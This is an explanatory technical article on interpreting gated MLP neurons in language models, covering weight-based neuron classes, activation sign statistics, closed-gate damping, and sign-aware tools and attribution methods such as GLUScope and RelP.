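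For the "cat" and "dog" neuron, with linear input weights (0, 0, 2) and output weights (1, 0, −2), the cosine is −0.89 before and after the flip. The third entry of the residual stream is 1 in the first context, where the neuron adds −11.4 to it, and −1 in the second, where the neuron adds +11.4. The neuron raises "cat" in the first context and lowers it in the second, but in both it adds a value to the third entry that has the opposite sign to that entry.

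### Amplifying "review" and "minus review"

Gerstner and Schütze use the word "review" to illustrate the opposite case. Suppose a neuron's linear input weights and output weights both point towards "review" and have length 1. Its gate weights are perpendicular to them and detect that a verb is likely to come next. If we ignore normalisation, the linear input value v measures how much "review" the residual stream contains. A negative v means the stream points away from "review", which they call "minus review".

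The neuron adds Swish(g) × v × w to the stream, so the new amount of "review" is

v + Swish(g) × v × (i · w) = v × (1 + Swish(g) × (i · w)).

| Gate value | "Review" before | Activation | "Review" after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | +5.7 | 7.7 | 3.86 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | −7.7 | 3.86 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| −1 | −2 | +0.54 | −1.46 | 0.73 |

With the gate open, the neuron raises the score of "review" when the input is "plus review" (first row) and lowers it when the input is "minus review" (second row). It therefore doesn't consistently promote the word, but it is a consistent amplifier because it multiplies whatever is already there by the same factor.

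The factor contains the gate value but not the linear input value. A researcher therefore needs only the sign of the gate value to tell whether a gated neuron amplifies or shrinks what its linear input weights detect, but needs the signs of both values to tell whether the neuron promotes "review" in a given text.

### Six classes and a threshold

Gerstner and Schütze sort neurons into six classes. They treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value is above 0.5, a cutoff they call relatively permissive.

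| Cosine of linear input and output weights | Gate weights aligned with output weights (absolute cosine above 0.5) | Gate weights not aligned with output weights |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| below −0.5 | depletion | conditional depletion |
| in between | proportional change | orthogonal output |

The neuron in the "review" example is a conditional enrichment neuron whose condition is that a verb is likely. The "cat" and "dog" neuron is a conditional depletion neuron, because the cosine between its gate weights and its output weights is only 0.32. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction that neither set of input weights detects. Gerstner and Schütze call neurons in the other five classes input manipulators.

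In an ideal enrichment or depletion neuron, all three weight vectors lie on one line. The gate value and the linear input value then always have the same sign or always have opposite signs, so the activation never changes sign and an ordinary role label would be enough. Real neurons can be far from this ideal. The "again" neuron is a depletion neuron, but its activation is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Gerstner and Schütze also label some neurons "atypical" because the neurons' two input weight vectors don't fit the pattern for their class. For example, a neuron is an atypical enrichment neuron if its input vectors are perpendicular and its output vector lies halfway between them, with a cosine of 0.71 with each.

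A depletion neuron can promote a token. Neuron 29.10900 in OLMo-7B is a conditional depletion neuron whose output weights point towards "these" and whose linear input weights point away from it. Its gate weights respond to "today" and "nowadays" and also point away from "these". When the residual stream favours such words and not "these", the gate and linear input values are both positive, and the neuron raises the score of "these" by depleting the "minus these" direction. It activates most strongly at the end of a sentence about how quickly social media tools change, where "these days" would be a plausible continuation.

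### Double checking

The gate weights and linear input weights of neuron 29.10900 detect much the same thing, although the angle between them is about 60 degrees. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. Two perpendicular vectors can both resemble a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1).

Double checking makes a neuron more selective. When the gate weights and the linear input weights are perpendicular, both values are positive for only a quarter of all possible directions of the residual stream, compared with half if the weights were identical. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this selectivity may be why conditional neurons are much more common than unconditional ones.

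Another of their examples is neuron 28.9766, a conditional enrichment neuron for "well". It activates most strongly on "Oh" just before ", well". Given the angle between its two sets of input weights, both values would be positive for about a third of all input directions.

This neuron behaves much like neuron 28.4737, an enrichment neuron for "review" which activates most strongly after the description of an e-book, just before "Reviews". The two are in different classes because the cosine between gate weights and output weights is 0.41 for "well" and 0.505 for "review". The "these" neuron has a cosine of −0.4992, so it would count as a plain depletion neuron if the threshold were 0.499. Gerstner and Schütze concede that the line between conditional and unconditional classes is somewhat arbitrary.

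### "When", and a second condition that sets the sign

In a proportional change neuron, the gate weights detect the direction the neuron writes to, and the linear input weights detect something else. The gate determines whether the neuron acts, and the linear input determines how strongly and with which sign.

Neuron 30.10972 in OLMo-7B does this for the word "when". Its output weights and its gate weights both point away from "when", so the gate opens if the residual stream doesn't favour the word. Its linear input weights point away from time-related words such as "timing" and "dates". The open gate then allows two outcomes:

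- If time-related words are present in the residual stream, the linear input value is negative. The activation is then negative too, which reverses the output weights, so the neuron promotes "when".
- If time-related words are absent, the linear input value and the activation are positive, and the neuron suppresses "when" further.

In the recorded activations, the neuron promotes more strongly than it suppresses. Labeling it a "suppression neuron" based on these output weights would be natural but wrong for its strongest activations.

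Those activations are odd, however. The strongest is on "at" in "puts you on multiple webpages at as soon as". Gerstner and Schütze found a similar text that contains "at when". They suspect that both texts are paraphrases of the same sentence, made by software that replaced the "once" in "at once" with a supposed synonym. Many of the neuron's other strong negative activations are also on "at" where "once" should follow. The neuron may have partly learned a quirk of badly rewritten web pages, so its strongest activations may be poor evidence of its role in ordinary text.

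Its class is also borderline. The cosine between its linear input weights and its output weights is −0.42, partly because the linear input weights also point towards "when" itself. With a threshold of 0.4, it would be a depletion neuron.

### From enrichment to depletion in 12 models

Gerstner and Schütze classified every MLP neuron in 12 gated models: four Llama models, two each from Gemma 2, OLMo and Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B and Yi-6B. The method uses only the weights, and computing the cosines took less than a minute per model.

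In Llama-3.2-3B, 75% of neurons are orthogonal output neurons. Conditional enrichment neurons make up more than 80% of the rest, or over 20% of all neurons, and the other four classes together make up less than 5%. Input manipulators are most common in layers 7 to 11, where they make up as much as half of all neurons.

For OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze also give exact counts, which the table shows with the atypical neurons included in each class.

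| Class | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Depletion | 847 | 0.2% |
| Enrichment | 260 | 0.1% |

These shares are far too large to come from chance alignments. A researcher can also label many more neurons this way than with role labels, which fit very few in OLMo-7B.

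Conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers of all 12 models. The median cosine between linear input weights and output weights is positive in the early layers of every model and negative at the end. The few input manipulators in late layers are often proportional change or depletion neurons. Some models depart from this pattern in certain layers. In Yi-6B, conditional enrichment neurons make up 68% of the first layer, then almost disappear until the middle layers. In OLMo-1B, 17% of the neurons in the tenth of 16 layers are conditional depletion neurons.

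Gerstner and Schütze propose that enrichment neurons in early layers add related information about a concept that later layers can use to recall facts. For example, one neuron in an early layer of OLMo-7B activates on "Egypt" and promotes "ian", the ending of "Egyptian". Gerstner and Schütze also suggest that depletion neurons remove information the model no longer needs for predicting the next token. Both ideas fit the layers where the neurons occur, but the 2025 paper doesn't test them.

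The weights show that few neurons simply copy what they detect. The cosines cluster well below 1, and Gerstner and Schütze almost never found the ideal version of any input manipulator class. The square of the cosine is the share of the output weights' squared length that lies along the linear input weights. That share is a quarter at the threshold of 0.5 and about half for the "review" neuron, whose cosine is 0.71. The rest of the output may be the related information that the enrichment hypothesis requires, but a neuron's class doesn't show what the rest is.

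The classes also lack sharp boundaries. Most orthogonal output neurons belong to clusters whose cosines are somewhat above or below zero, rather than to a separate group at zero. The median cosine doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is better evidence than the class counts for the shift across layers.

### Closed gates reverse the label

When its gate value is slightly negative, an amplifier weakens what it detects, as the last two rows of the "review" table show, and a depletion neuron reinforces what it detects. This is how the neuron for "again" promotes that word after "once". The effect is weak in a single neuron, but *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026), a study of ten gated models, reports that it is not weak across a whole layer.

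They sort neurons only by the sign of the dot product between a neuron's linear input weights and its output weights, after adjusting for the layer normalisation weights. A neuron is "strengthening" if the sign is positive and "weakening" otherwise. Because they set no threshold, these groups also include neurons that Gerstner and Schütze would count as orthogonal output. Between 53% and 91% of the neurons in the middle layers are strengthening. But at a typical token, between 62% and 83% of the gates are closed (the gate value is zero or negative), and strengthening neurons with negative gate values subtract a little of what they detect.

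Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured the combined effect by removing the previous layer's contribution from an MLP layer's input and recording how the output changed. The MLP responds to the contribution by canceling part of it, and they call the canceled part the damping. Strengthening neurons with closed gates accounted for between 71% and 140% of the damping. The figure can exceed 100% because strengthening neurons with open gates counteract it. The MLPs also damped random directions, by 15% to 46% on average, so the effect was not specific to the previous layer's contribution.

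An intervention on Qwen2.5-0.5B supports this explanation. Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training the model while gradually shrinking Swish's negative outputs to zero. The damping fell from 0.336 to −0.002, whereas the same training with normal Swish left it at 0.320. The altered model also predicted text worse, with a loss of 2.888 instead of 2.723.

This complicates the idea that early-middle layers enrich concepts. For most tokens, conditional enrichment neurons there probably remove a little of what they detect. They could still enrich a concept strongly at the few tokens that open their gates, such as "Egypt". The two effects can coexist because the damping is an average over directions, and the MLPs amplify between a fifth and a third of individual directions. We can't tell from cosines alone which effect matters more for the model's predictions.

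The terms "strengthening" and "weakening" come from *Weakening neurons*, a paper by Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze accepted at EMNLP 2026. It found that weakening neurons have a strong effect when their gate values are negative, as Dam and Gopalakrishnan report. In that state, a weakening neuron reinforces what its linear input weights detect. The name describes what the neuron does when its gate is open, so it is misleading when the gate value is negative.

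### Why the contrast with GPT-2 and OPT does not isolate gating

In GPT-2, neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights are mostly in earlier layers, as Gerstner and Schütze point out using cosines that Gurnee and colleagues computed. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis found early neurons in the ungated OPT models that detect specific tokens and then remove information about them from the residual stream. In the 12 gated models, depletion occurs in late layers. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that the internal structure of gated models is quite different from that of older ones.

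Besides lacking a gate, however, GPT-2 and OPT differ from the newer models in their training data, how they represent token positions and the kind of normalisation they use. The evidence on OPT also doesn't come from cosines, so OPT's token-detecting neurons may not be depletion neurons in the same sense.

Newer training data and position encodings probably do not fully explain the difference in weights. Oh and colleagues trained ungated GELU models on recent web text with the rotary position encoding that Llama also uses. In their 405-million-parameter models, output weights opposed input weights in 83.2% of neurons, compared with half before training. These ungated models therefore have the negative cosines seen in older models, despite the newer data and encoding, which makes the gate a more likely cause of the difference.

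Models with different weights can still behave alike, however, because the same cosine can have opposite effects in gated and ungated models. Suppose the residual stream moves slightly in the direction of a neuron's linear input weights, with the gate value fixed. A gated neuron's contribution then changes in proportion to Swish(g) × w, which points against w when the gate value is negative. An ungated GELU neuron's contribution changes in proportion to the slope of GELU, which is positive for any pre-activation above −0.75 and never falls below −0.13. A gated model can therefore damp a direction with positive cosines and negative gate values, while an ungated one needs negative cosines. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found this split. In GPT-2 and a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the damping came from active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights.

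Gated and ungated models look more alike when measured on actual text. Oh and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with its average response to small changes in its input, and picked the 16 neurons with the strongest match or opposition in each layer. In OLMo-1B, a gated model, most of these neurons opposed what they responded to in every layer except the last, where they amplified it. Judged by its weights alone, the same model shows enrichment in its early layers and depletion at the end. Closed gates would explain this reversal. At least part of the contrast with GPT-2 may therefore come from how gated models store this opposition in their weights, rather than from how much of it they have.

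## How often neurons change sign across a whole model

Role labels such as "prediction neuron" depend on the sign of a neuron's activation, which can vary within one neuron, as it does in the "again" neuron. How common such neurons are depends on what one measures. Suppose a neuron has an activation of −0.1 at 900 out of 1,000 tokens and +5 at the other 100. It is mostly negative by frequency but mostly positive by size, because its positive activations add up to 500 and its negative ones to only 90. Either sign could account for most of its effect on predictions, since that effect depends on how likely the affected tokens already were and on how the rest of the model responds.

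### The Gaussian baseline

Assume that a neuron's gate value and linear input value are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. This means that each follows a bell curve centred on zero, and so does any weighted sum of the two. If their correlation is r, they have the same sign with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

The formula follows from geometry if the residual stream has no preferred direction. Only the residual stream's component in the plane containing the gate weights and the linear input weights affects the gate and linear input values. In this plane, the gate value changes sign across the line perpendicular to the gate weights, and the linear input value changes sign across the line perpendicular to the linear input weights. If the angle between the two weight vectors is θ, these lines also cross at angle θ, and the signs disagree inside two opposite wedges of that angle, which cover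 θ/π of all directions. Since r is the cosine of θ, the signs agree with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π, which is equal to the formula above.

A SwiGLU activation is positive whenever the two signs agree, so the formula also gives the share of tokens with a positive activation. That share is 50% at a correlation of 0 and about 75% at 0.72, and it reaches 90% only at 0.95.

In the 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the cosine between a neuron's gate weights and its linear input weights is near zero for most neurons. As a baseline, this suggests that a typical gated neuron would have positive and negative activations about equally often.

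A neuron's gate and linear input values can be correlated even when their weights are perpendicular. The cosine between the weights equals the correlation between the values only if the residual stream varies equally in all directions. Suppose the stream has two independent entries, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. If a neuron has gate weights (1, 1) and linear input weights (1, −1), the cosine between them is zero. But both values depend mostly on the first entry, so their correlation is 0.8 and their signs agree about 80% of the time.

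### The residual stream is not centred on zero

The baseline also assumes that the gate value and the linear input value both average to zero, which is false in trained models. Let b be the average of the normalised residual stream vectors that enter an MLP layer. Because the dot product is linear, a neuron's average gate value in a model without biases is its gate weights · b, and its average linear input value is its linear input weights · b. Each average is zero only if the corresponding weights are perpendicular to b.

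Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, measured the effect of b in nine models. Three of them have gates in the sense used here: Qwen2.5-1.5B, TinyLlama-1.1B and SmolLM2. The other six (Phi-2, GPT-2 medium, two Pythia models and two OPT models) do not, but Tuomi uses the word "gate" for the activation function of any neuron.

The median neuron's average gate value lay between −4.14 and −0.37 in Qwen, depending on the layer, and between −0.21 and −0.07 in TinyLlama. In copies of the same models with random weights, the median was within 0.01 of zero and gates were open about half the time. Training therefore pushes gate values below zero, much further in Qwen than in TinyLlama. In the earliest Qwen layer that Tuomi sampled, gates were typically open at only 0.4% of positions.

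An intervention on Qwen confirmed that the average vector is responsible. When Tuomi removed the residual stream's component along the average direction at one layer, the share of open gates rose by 30 percentage points. Doubling the component lowered the share by 8 points, and removing the same amount along a random direction changed it by only 0.01 points.

The cosines between a neuron's own weight vectors do not reveal this offset, and a weak alignment with b is enough to produce it. In Phi-2, the cosine between a neuron's input weights and b has a median absolute value of only 0.07 to 0.12, depending on the layer. The offset also depends on the kind of text. Tuomi found that the Phi-2 average from prose had a cosine of 0.97 to 0.98 with averages from new prose, but only 0.76 to 0.84 with averages from code. If gated models behave similarly, sign frequencies measured on prose may not hold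 for code.

### What the offsets do to the sign

Suppose a neuron's gate value and linear input value are independent, the gate is open at a share p of tokens, and the linear input value is positive at a share q. The activation is then positive at a share

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

If either p or q is one half, the product on the right is zero and the split stays even. An offset in the gate value alone therefore doesn't make such a neuron's sign more predictable. It only makes most activations weak, because the gate is usually closed.

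An offset in both values changes the split. If the gate is closed at 80% of tokens and the linear input value is negative at 80%, the activation is positive at 68% of tokens. But nearly all of these positive activations are weak because the gate is closed. When the gate is open and strong activations are possible, 80% of activations are negative. This neuron's most common sign is therefore the opposite of its usual sign when it is strongly active.

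Tuomi says the effect in gated models is in the gate branch. Algebraically, the linear input value can have an offset too, but Tuomi did not report averages for it, so Tuomi's measurements don't show how large that offset usually is. The "again" neuron has one, since its linear input value is negative at 85% of tokens.

That neuron also shows how far offsets can move a neuron from the baseline. In the *GLUScope* version of its weights, the cosine of 0.72 implies that the signs agree at about 75% of tokens, but in OLMo's training text they agree at 32% at most. The correlation could still be 0.72 if the average gate value were 0.94 standard deviations above zero and the average linear input value were 1.04 below. A Gaussian model with these offsets gives an open gate and a negative linear input value at 67.8% of tokens, and two negative values at 17.3%, close to the measured 67.7% and 17.34%.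 The match shows that offsets of about one standard deviation are large enough to make the signs disagree at most tokens. It isn't evidence that the values are Gaussian, because two adjustable offsets can easily fit two measured shares.

The bell curve is itself an approximation. Kong and colleagues selected their Wasserstein neurons because the distribution of their gate values is far from a bell curve, and for such neurons even the correct averages and correlation would not determine how often each sign occurs.

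### Sign counts for every neuron in OLMo-7B

Measured counts avoid all of these assumptions. The dataset behind *GLUScope* contains counts of the four sign combinations for every MLP neuron in OLMo-7B. The counts come from a run over 20 million tokens, which took about five days on one GPU.

In the *GLUScope* paper, Gerstner and Schütze used the counts to find a strong negative correlation across the model between how often a neuron's gate is open and the cosine between its linear input weights and its output weights. Neurons that amplify what they detect tend to have closed gates, and neurons that deplete it tend to have open ones. The "again" neuron fits this pattern, with a cosine of −0.85 and a gate that is open on more than two thirds of tokens. The paper gives no correlation coefficient, and its printed code covers only one of the 32 layers.

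The sign flip doesn't affect this result, because it changes neither the share of open gates nor the cosine. But it changes the share of positive activations, for example from 30% to 70%. A correlation between that share and the cosine would therefore mostly reflect which version of each neuron happened to come out of training.

The correlation describes only the gate, so it doesn't show how often a neuron's activation changes sign. It does suggest where the frequency of a sign is likely to be a poor guide to the size of the activations. In OLMo-7B, more than a third of all neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. If their gates are usually closed, a count of their signs mostly reflects weak activations. For depletion neurons, more of the count comes from open gates, where activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative.

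*GLUScope* gives the sign counts of the "again" neuron but no summary for the whole model. A researcher could compute one from the published data. For each neuron, they would add up the shares of the two combinations that give a positive activation, do the same for the two that give a negative one, and keep the smaller total. This number ranges from 0%, for a neuron that never changes sign, to 50%. It is the same for both versions of a neuron, because the flip only swaps the two totals. Its distribution over all 352,256 neurons would show how common mixed signs are by frequency.

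### Strong activations are often one-sided

The frequency of sign changes may overstate the problem. The six OLMo neurons that Gerstner and Schütze studied in detail suggest that strong activations are more consistent in sign. Over 20 million tokens, the "review" neuron's activations ranged from −2.25 to 13.75, so every activation above 2.25 in magnitude was positive. In four of the six neurons, the largest activation of one sign is roughly five to six times the largest of the other.

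The Gaussian baseline also predicts some imbalance of this kind. The product of two numbers is a quarter of the square of their sum minus a quarter of the square of their difference, so a large positive product requires a large sum, and a large negative product requires a large difference. If the gate value and the linear input value have equal spreads and correlation r, the variance of their sum is proportional to 1 + r and the variance of their difference to 1 − r. For strongly open gates, Swish(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to the product of the two values. In a very large sample, the magnitudes of the largest positive and largest negative activations should therefore be in a ratio of about (1 + r) to (1 − r).

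The table compares this prediction with the measured extremes, using each neuron's cosine as r and the 2025 version of the weights.

| Main token | Larger side | Measured ratio | Larger side in the baseline | Baseline ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "review" | positive | 6.1 | positive | 3.2 |
| "well" | positive | 5.1 | positive | 2.8 |
| "these" | positive | 5.9 | positive | 3.0 |
| "when" | negative | 2.3 | negative | 2.7 |
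| "there" | positive | 6.2 | negative | 1.1 |
| "again" | positive | 1.5 | negative | 6.1 |

For "review", "well" and "these", the baseline correctly predicts which sign is more common and accounts for about half of the ratio. For "there", it predicts almost no imbalance, though this neuron has the largest. Its gate weights and linear input weights are almost perpendicular, but both point partly towards "here". If the residual stream varies more along that direction than along others, the gate value and the linear input value would still be correlated, as in the example with two entries.

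The one-sided neurons are the best evidence that a role label can work in a gated model. The label would have to come from recorded activations instead of the output weights, and it would apply only above a certain strength. "Promotes 'review' when the activation is stronger than 2.25" was always true in this sample, and most people who call something a "review neuron" probably mean little more than that. For the "again" neuron, the same approach would give a label covering only activations between 3.48 and 5.12.

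These six neurons are not a typical sample, so most neurons are probably less one-sided. In three of the four neurons with the greatest imbalance, the cosine between the two sets of input weights is about 0.5. Most neurons have a cosine near zero, where the baseline predicts no imbalance. Each extreme also comes from a single token, so the ratios don't show how many strong activations a neuron has on either side.

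### The neurons behind a prediction

A third approach looks only at neurons that contribute to the model's predictions. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, did this for predictions that the model gave a probability of at least 0.3. For each prediction, Oskin calculated how much every component added to the predicted token's score relative to the average token. This is the direct-effect formula with the average unembedding vector subtracted from the token's own. Oskin then ranked the components and kept the top ones until they accounted for 90% of the net total. The median set had 101 components in Llama-3.2-1B and 132 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

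Removing the top 8 of these components was enough to change the median prediction in Llama-3.2-1B, and removing the top 32 was enough in Qwen2.5-1.5B. By contrast, removing up to a hundred random components changed fewer than 5% of predictions across the 12 publicly available models that Oskin tested.

Oskin recorded the signs of the activations in two gated models and two ungated ones, GPT-2 and a GELU model that Oskin trained with the same architecture. In the gated models, nearly half of the activations were negative:

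| Model | Type | Negative activations | Correct edits, sign ignored | Correct edits among negative activations, sign ignored | Correct edits, sign included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ungated | 0% | 97% | none to test | 97% |
| Oskin's GELU model | ungated | 4% | 92% | 0% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | gated | 48% | 52% | 4% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | gated | 47% | 57% | 11% | 97% |

Every component in these sets raises the score of the predicted token. If its activation is negative, its output weights must point away from that token. In the two gated models, vocabulary projection would therefore show the predicted token as suppressed by almost half of the neurons that promoted it.

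The last three columns come from a test of the token lists. Oskin listed the tokens that a component's output weights promote, amplified the component, and checked whether those tokens' scores rose more than the scores of tokens listed for other components. When the lists ignored the activation's sign, edits to components with negative activations almost always failed. Taking the sign into account raised the success rate in both gated models to about GPT-2's level. In Llama-3.2-1B, the edits then raised the listed tokens' scores by 1.05, compared with 0.02 for tokens listed for other components and −0.01 for random tokens.

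Most of this result follows from arithmetic, because amplifying a negative activation pushes the residual stream further against the output weights. Later layers could have cancelled or reversed the change, but in the test they rarely did. The more informative finding is that the problem affects nearly half of the neurons involved.

Oskin's components include MLP neurons and attention channels, which are single dimensions of an attention head, each with its own output vector. Channels make up 34% of the sets in both gated models, but the sign figures probably exclude them. No activation function keeps a channel's value positive, and channels make up 22% of the sets in GPT-2, so including them should have produced some negative values there. If the figures included channels and half the channels were negative, the negative share among MLP neurons would still be about 47% in Llama-3.2-1B and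 45% in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Oskin measured the sign in only two models, both with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, but applied other parts of the method to ten gated models, including two with 7 billion. More than 80% of the components in each of the two models' sets are in the last quarter of the layers, so the results provide little evidence about early neurons, which influence predictions mainly through later layers.

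### Half of all activations or half of all neurons

Oskin's count would come out near 50% whether every neuron always kept the same sign or was positive half the time and negative half the time, so a share of 47% or 48% does not show that individual neurons change sign. If every neuron kept its sign, about half would always be positive and the other half always negative, because training is equally likely to produce either version of a gated neuron. Ignoring the sign would spoil about half of the edits in both cases.

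In the imaginary model with constant signs, a researcher could record each neuron's sign once, flip the neurons that are always negative, and then use "prediction" and "suppression" exactly as in GPT-2, but this correction would not work in the model with mixed signs. Oskin's results show that a researcher cannot read direction from the output weights of an unfamiliar gated neuron, but they are compatible with both imaginary models.

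Data from the same predictions could hardly show how often neurons change sign, because most of the distinct components appeared in only one prediction's set (78% in Llama-3.2-1B and 82% in Qwen2.5-1.5B). A neuron that appears once has only one observed sign. Testing whether its sign changes would require many predictions to which the same neuron contributes, including those where it lowers the score of the predicted token.

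Real models probably lie between these extremes. The "review" neuron has a nearly constant sign when strongly active, while the "again" neuron clearly has mixed signs. Most neurons have near-zero cosines, which is evidence for mixed signs, but unequal variance and offsets in the residual stream could make many of them more consistent than the baseline suggests.

### Small activations can still matter

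A neuron that is one-sided by size may still have important activations on its weaker side. A weak activation can matter more than a strong one if it affects a token that is already a plausible next token, as the "again" neuron probably does after "once".

A neuron's contribution to the score also does not capture its full effect. In Oskin's GELU model, removing the top components lowered the predicted token's score by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components partly compensated. If gated models compensate similarly, separate totals of positive and negative contributions will overstate how much each group matters.

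Many small activations can also have a large combined effect, as Kong and colleagues found when they zeroed negative gate values. A similar test would zero only the activations on a neuron's weaker side and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. For the "review" neuron, this would mean removing every negative activation, all of which have a magnitude of 2.25 or less. If the predictions hardly changed, saying that the neuron promotes "review" would leave out little of importance.

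## Methods that keep track of the sign

Oskin's edits showed that once a researcher knows the sign of a gated neuron's activation in a given text, the neuron's output weights indicate what it promotes there as reliably as they do in GPT-2. The difficulty is finding the sign, which researchers have done by sorting example texts, tracing individual predictions, decomposing the weights, and raising and lowering activations.

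### Sorting example texts by sign

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run the model on a large body of text and read the passages with the highest activations. Neuroscope, a website that Neel Nanda published in 2022, shows such passages for a range of models. This method misses little with a GELU neuron. But the "when" neuron in OLMo-7B has its strongest activations on the negative side, and a list of its highest activations would leave them out.

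Ranking by absolute value doesn't solve the problem, because the stronger side then crowds out the weaker one. Separate lists for positive and negative activations are better, but each still mixes open and closed gates, and the largest activations usually come from open gates. Gerstner and Schütze therefore built *GLUScope* around four lists, one for each sign combination. The procedure has four steps:

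1. Draw a random sample of the model's training texts and cut each one off after 1,024 tokens.
2. Run the model on the sample. At every token, note which sign combination each neuron is in and add one to that count.
3. For each combination, keep the average and the 16 most extreme values of four quantities: the gate value, Swish of the gate value, the linear input value and the activation. Each text can appear only once in a list, so a single text with many strong activations can't fill it.
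4. Show the counts, averages and texts for one neuron on a web page.

This gives 256 stored extremes per neuron, or about 90 million for OLMo-7B. Collecting them took five days on one A100 data-centre GPU, at about 46 tokens per second. A model this size normally runs far faster on that GPU, so most of the time probably went into record-keeping. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that more efficient code may be possible. The run is needed only once per model, and producing a page for another neuron then takes 30 to 60 seconds.

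Such a record is still usable after the sign flip, which swaps the lists for positive and negative linear input values but keeps the texts in each list together.

The main gap is the middle of the range, because the lists contain only extremes. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, a set of tools for small models such as GPT-2 small, also shows texts from other ranges, for example the bottom 50% of activations. Showing texts from such ranges for each of the four sign combinations would make it possible to check whether a pattern in the top 16 texts continues among ordinary activations. The *GLUScope* pages show which token came next in the text but not the probability the model assigned to it, so a reader can't tell whether the neuron's contribution made any difference.

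*GLUScope* does not work directly on mixture-of-experts models, where a neuron has an activation only when the router picks its expert. In gpt-oss-120b, a run over 20 million tokens would give the average neuron only about 625,000 observations, spread over four sign combinations.

### Describing each pole separately

A simpler approach is to treat the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation range as two units, or poles, and describe each separately. The activation's sign is fixed within a pole, so the output weights are enough to determine which tokens that pole promotes. A gated neuron then resembles a pair of GPT-2 neurons with opposite output weights.

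*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates how many functions poles have in Qwen3-32B, an open model with gated neurons. According to the figures the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related functions, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

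These are shares of poles, and each neuron has two, one positive and one negative. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole, depending on whether the poles that lack one tend to belong to the same neurons. A neuron's two main jobs may well differ, so the estimate fits a model in which most neurons do one thing when positive and something else when negative.

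The unit also matters for comparisons with earlier work. In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL seemed interpretable. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata has now rechecked a random sample of 500 of these neurons with modern AI tools and thinks about 70% have one main meaning. As thezvi points out, the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. GPT-2 neurons have only one strong side, so it is fairer to compare the 90% of Qwen's poles with the 70% of GPT-2's neurons.

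Cammarata calls the Qwen audit preliminary, and a technical companion paper is still to come, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still seem to mix meanings. He called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one concept with offshoots, but a stricter judge could count two or three concepts.

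The Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. When tracking the sign, the most likely omission is a weak activation that occurs when the gate is closed. For example, the "again" neuron activates weakly on "once" with its gate closed, and these activations share a pole with its stronger activations on words like "door". The pole determines the direction in which a neuron pushes, but one pole can include two sign combinations with different triggers.

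### Multiplying the activation by its effect

Example texts show when a neuron is active. Signed attribution instead measures what the neuron contributes to one particular prediction. A researcher picks a number to explain, such as the score of the next token, and calculates for each neuron

attribution = activation × (change in that number per unit of activation).

For a neuron in the last layer, the second factor is (w · u) / s with s held fixed, so the attribution is the direct effect from the GPT-2 formula. For earlier neurons, the second factor is a gradient that also includes effects through later layers.

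The sign flip reverses both factors, so the attribution is the same for either version of a gated neuron.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied attribution to the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B to find circuits, small sets of neurons that produce a particular behaviour. An ordinary gradient can mislead in a deep network because it describes only very small changes. They therefore used RelP, which first simplifies the model around the given input by holding the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors and the sigmoid factor inside Swish at their actual values. A gated neuron's activation then becomes a constant times the gate value times the linear input value.

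Doubling the neuron's input would double both the gate and the linear input, and so quadruple the activation, which is their product. A plain gradient therefore attributes the full activation to each of them, and total attribution would double every time it passed through an MLP layer. RelP halves the gradient at this multiplication, which keeps the total constant from layer to layer.

The main test was subject-verb agreement, as in "The parents are". Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by attribution, kept the top ones and fixed all the others at their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing those neurons instead eliminated almost all of it. RelP needs one backward pass per prompt, while the older method they tested needs ten.

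### What signed attribution leaves out

An attribution score includes the sign, but later steps can discard it. Arora and colleagues average the scores over many prompts to find the neurons behind a task. Suppose a neuron always raises "are" over "is". It helps when the subject is plural and does equal harm when the subject is singular, so its average attribution is zero if both kinds of prompt are equally common. A gated neuron that raises "are" after plural subjects and "is" after singular ones helps in both cases and gets a high average. Averaging therefore finds neurons that change sign usefully, but misses neurons that help on some prompts and do harm on others.

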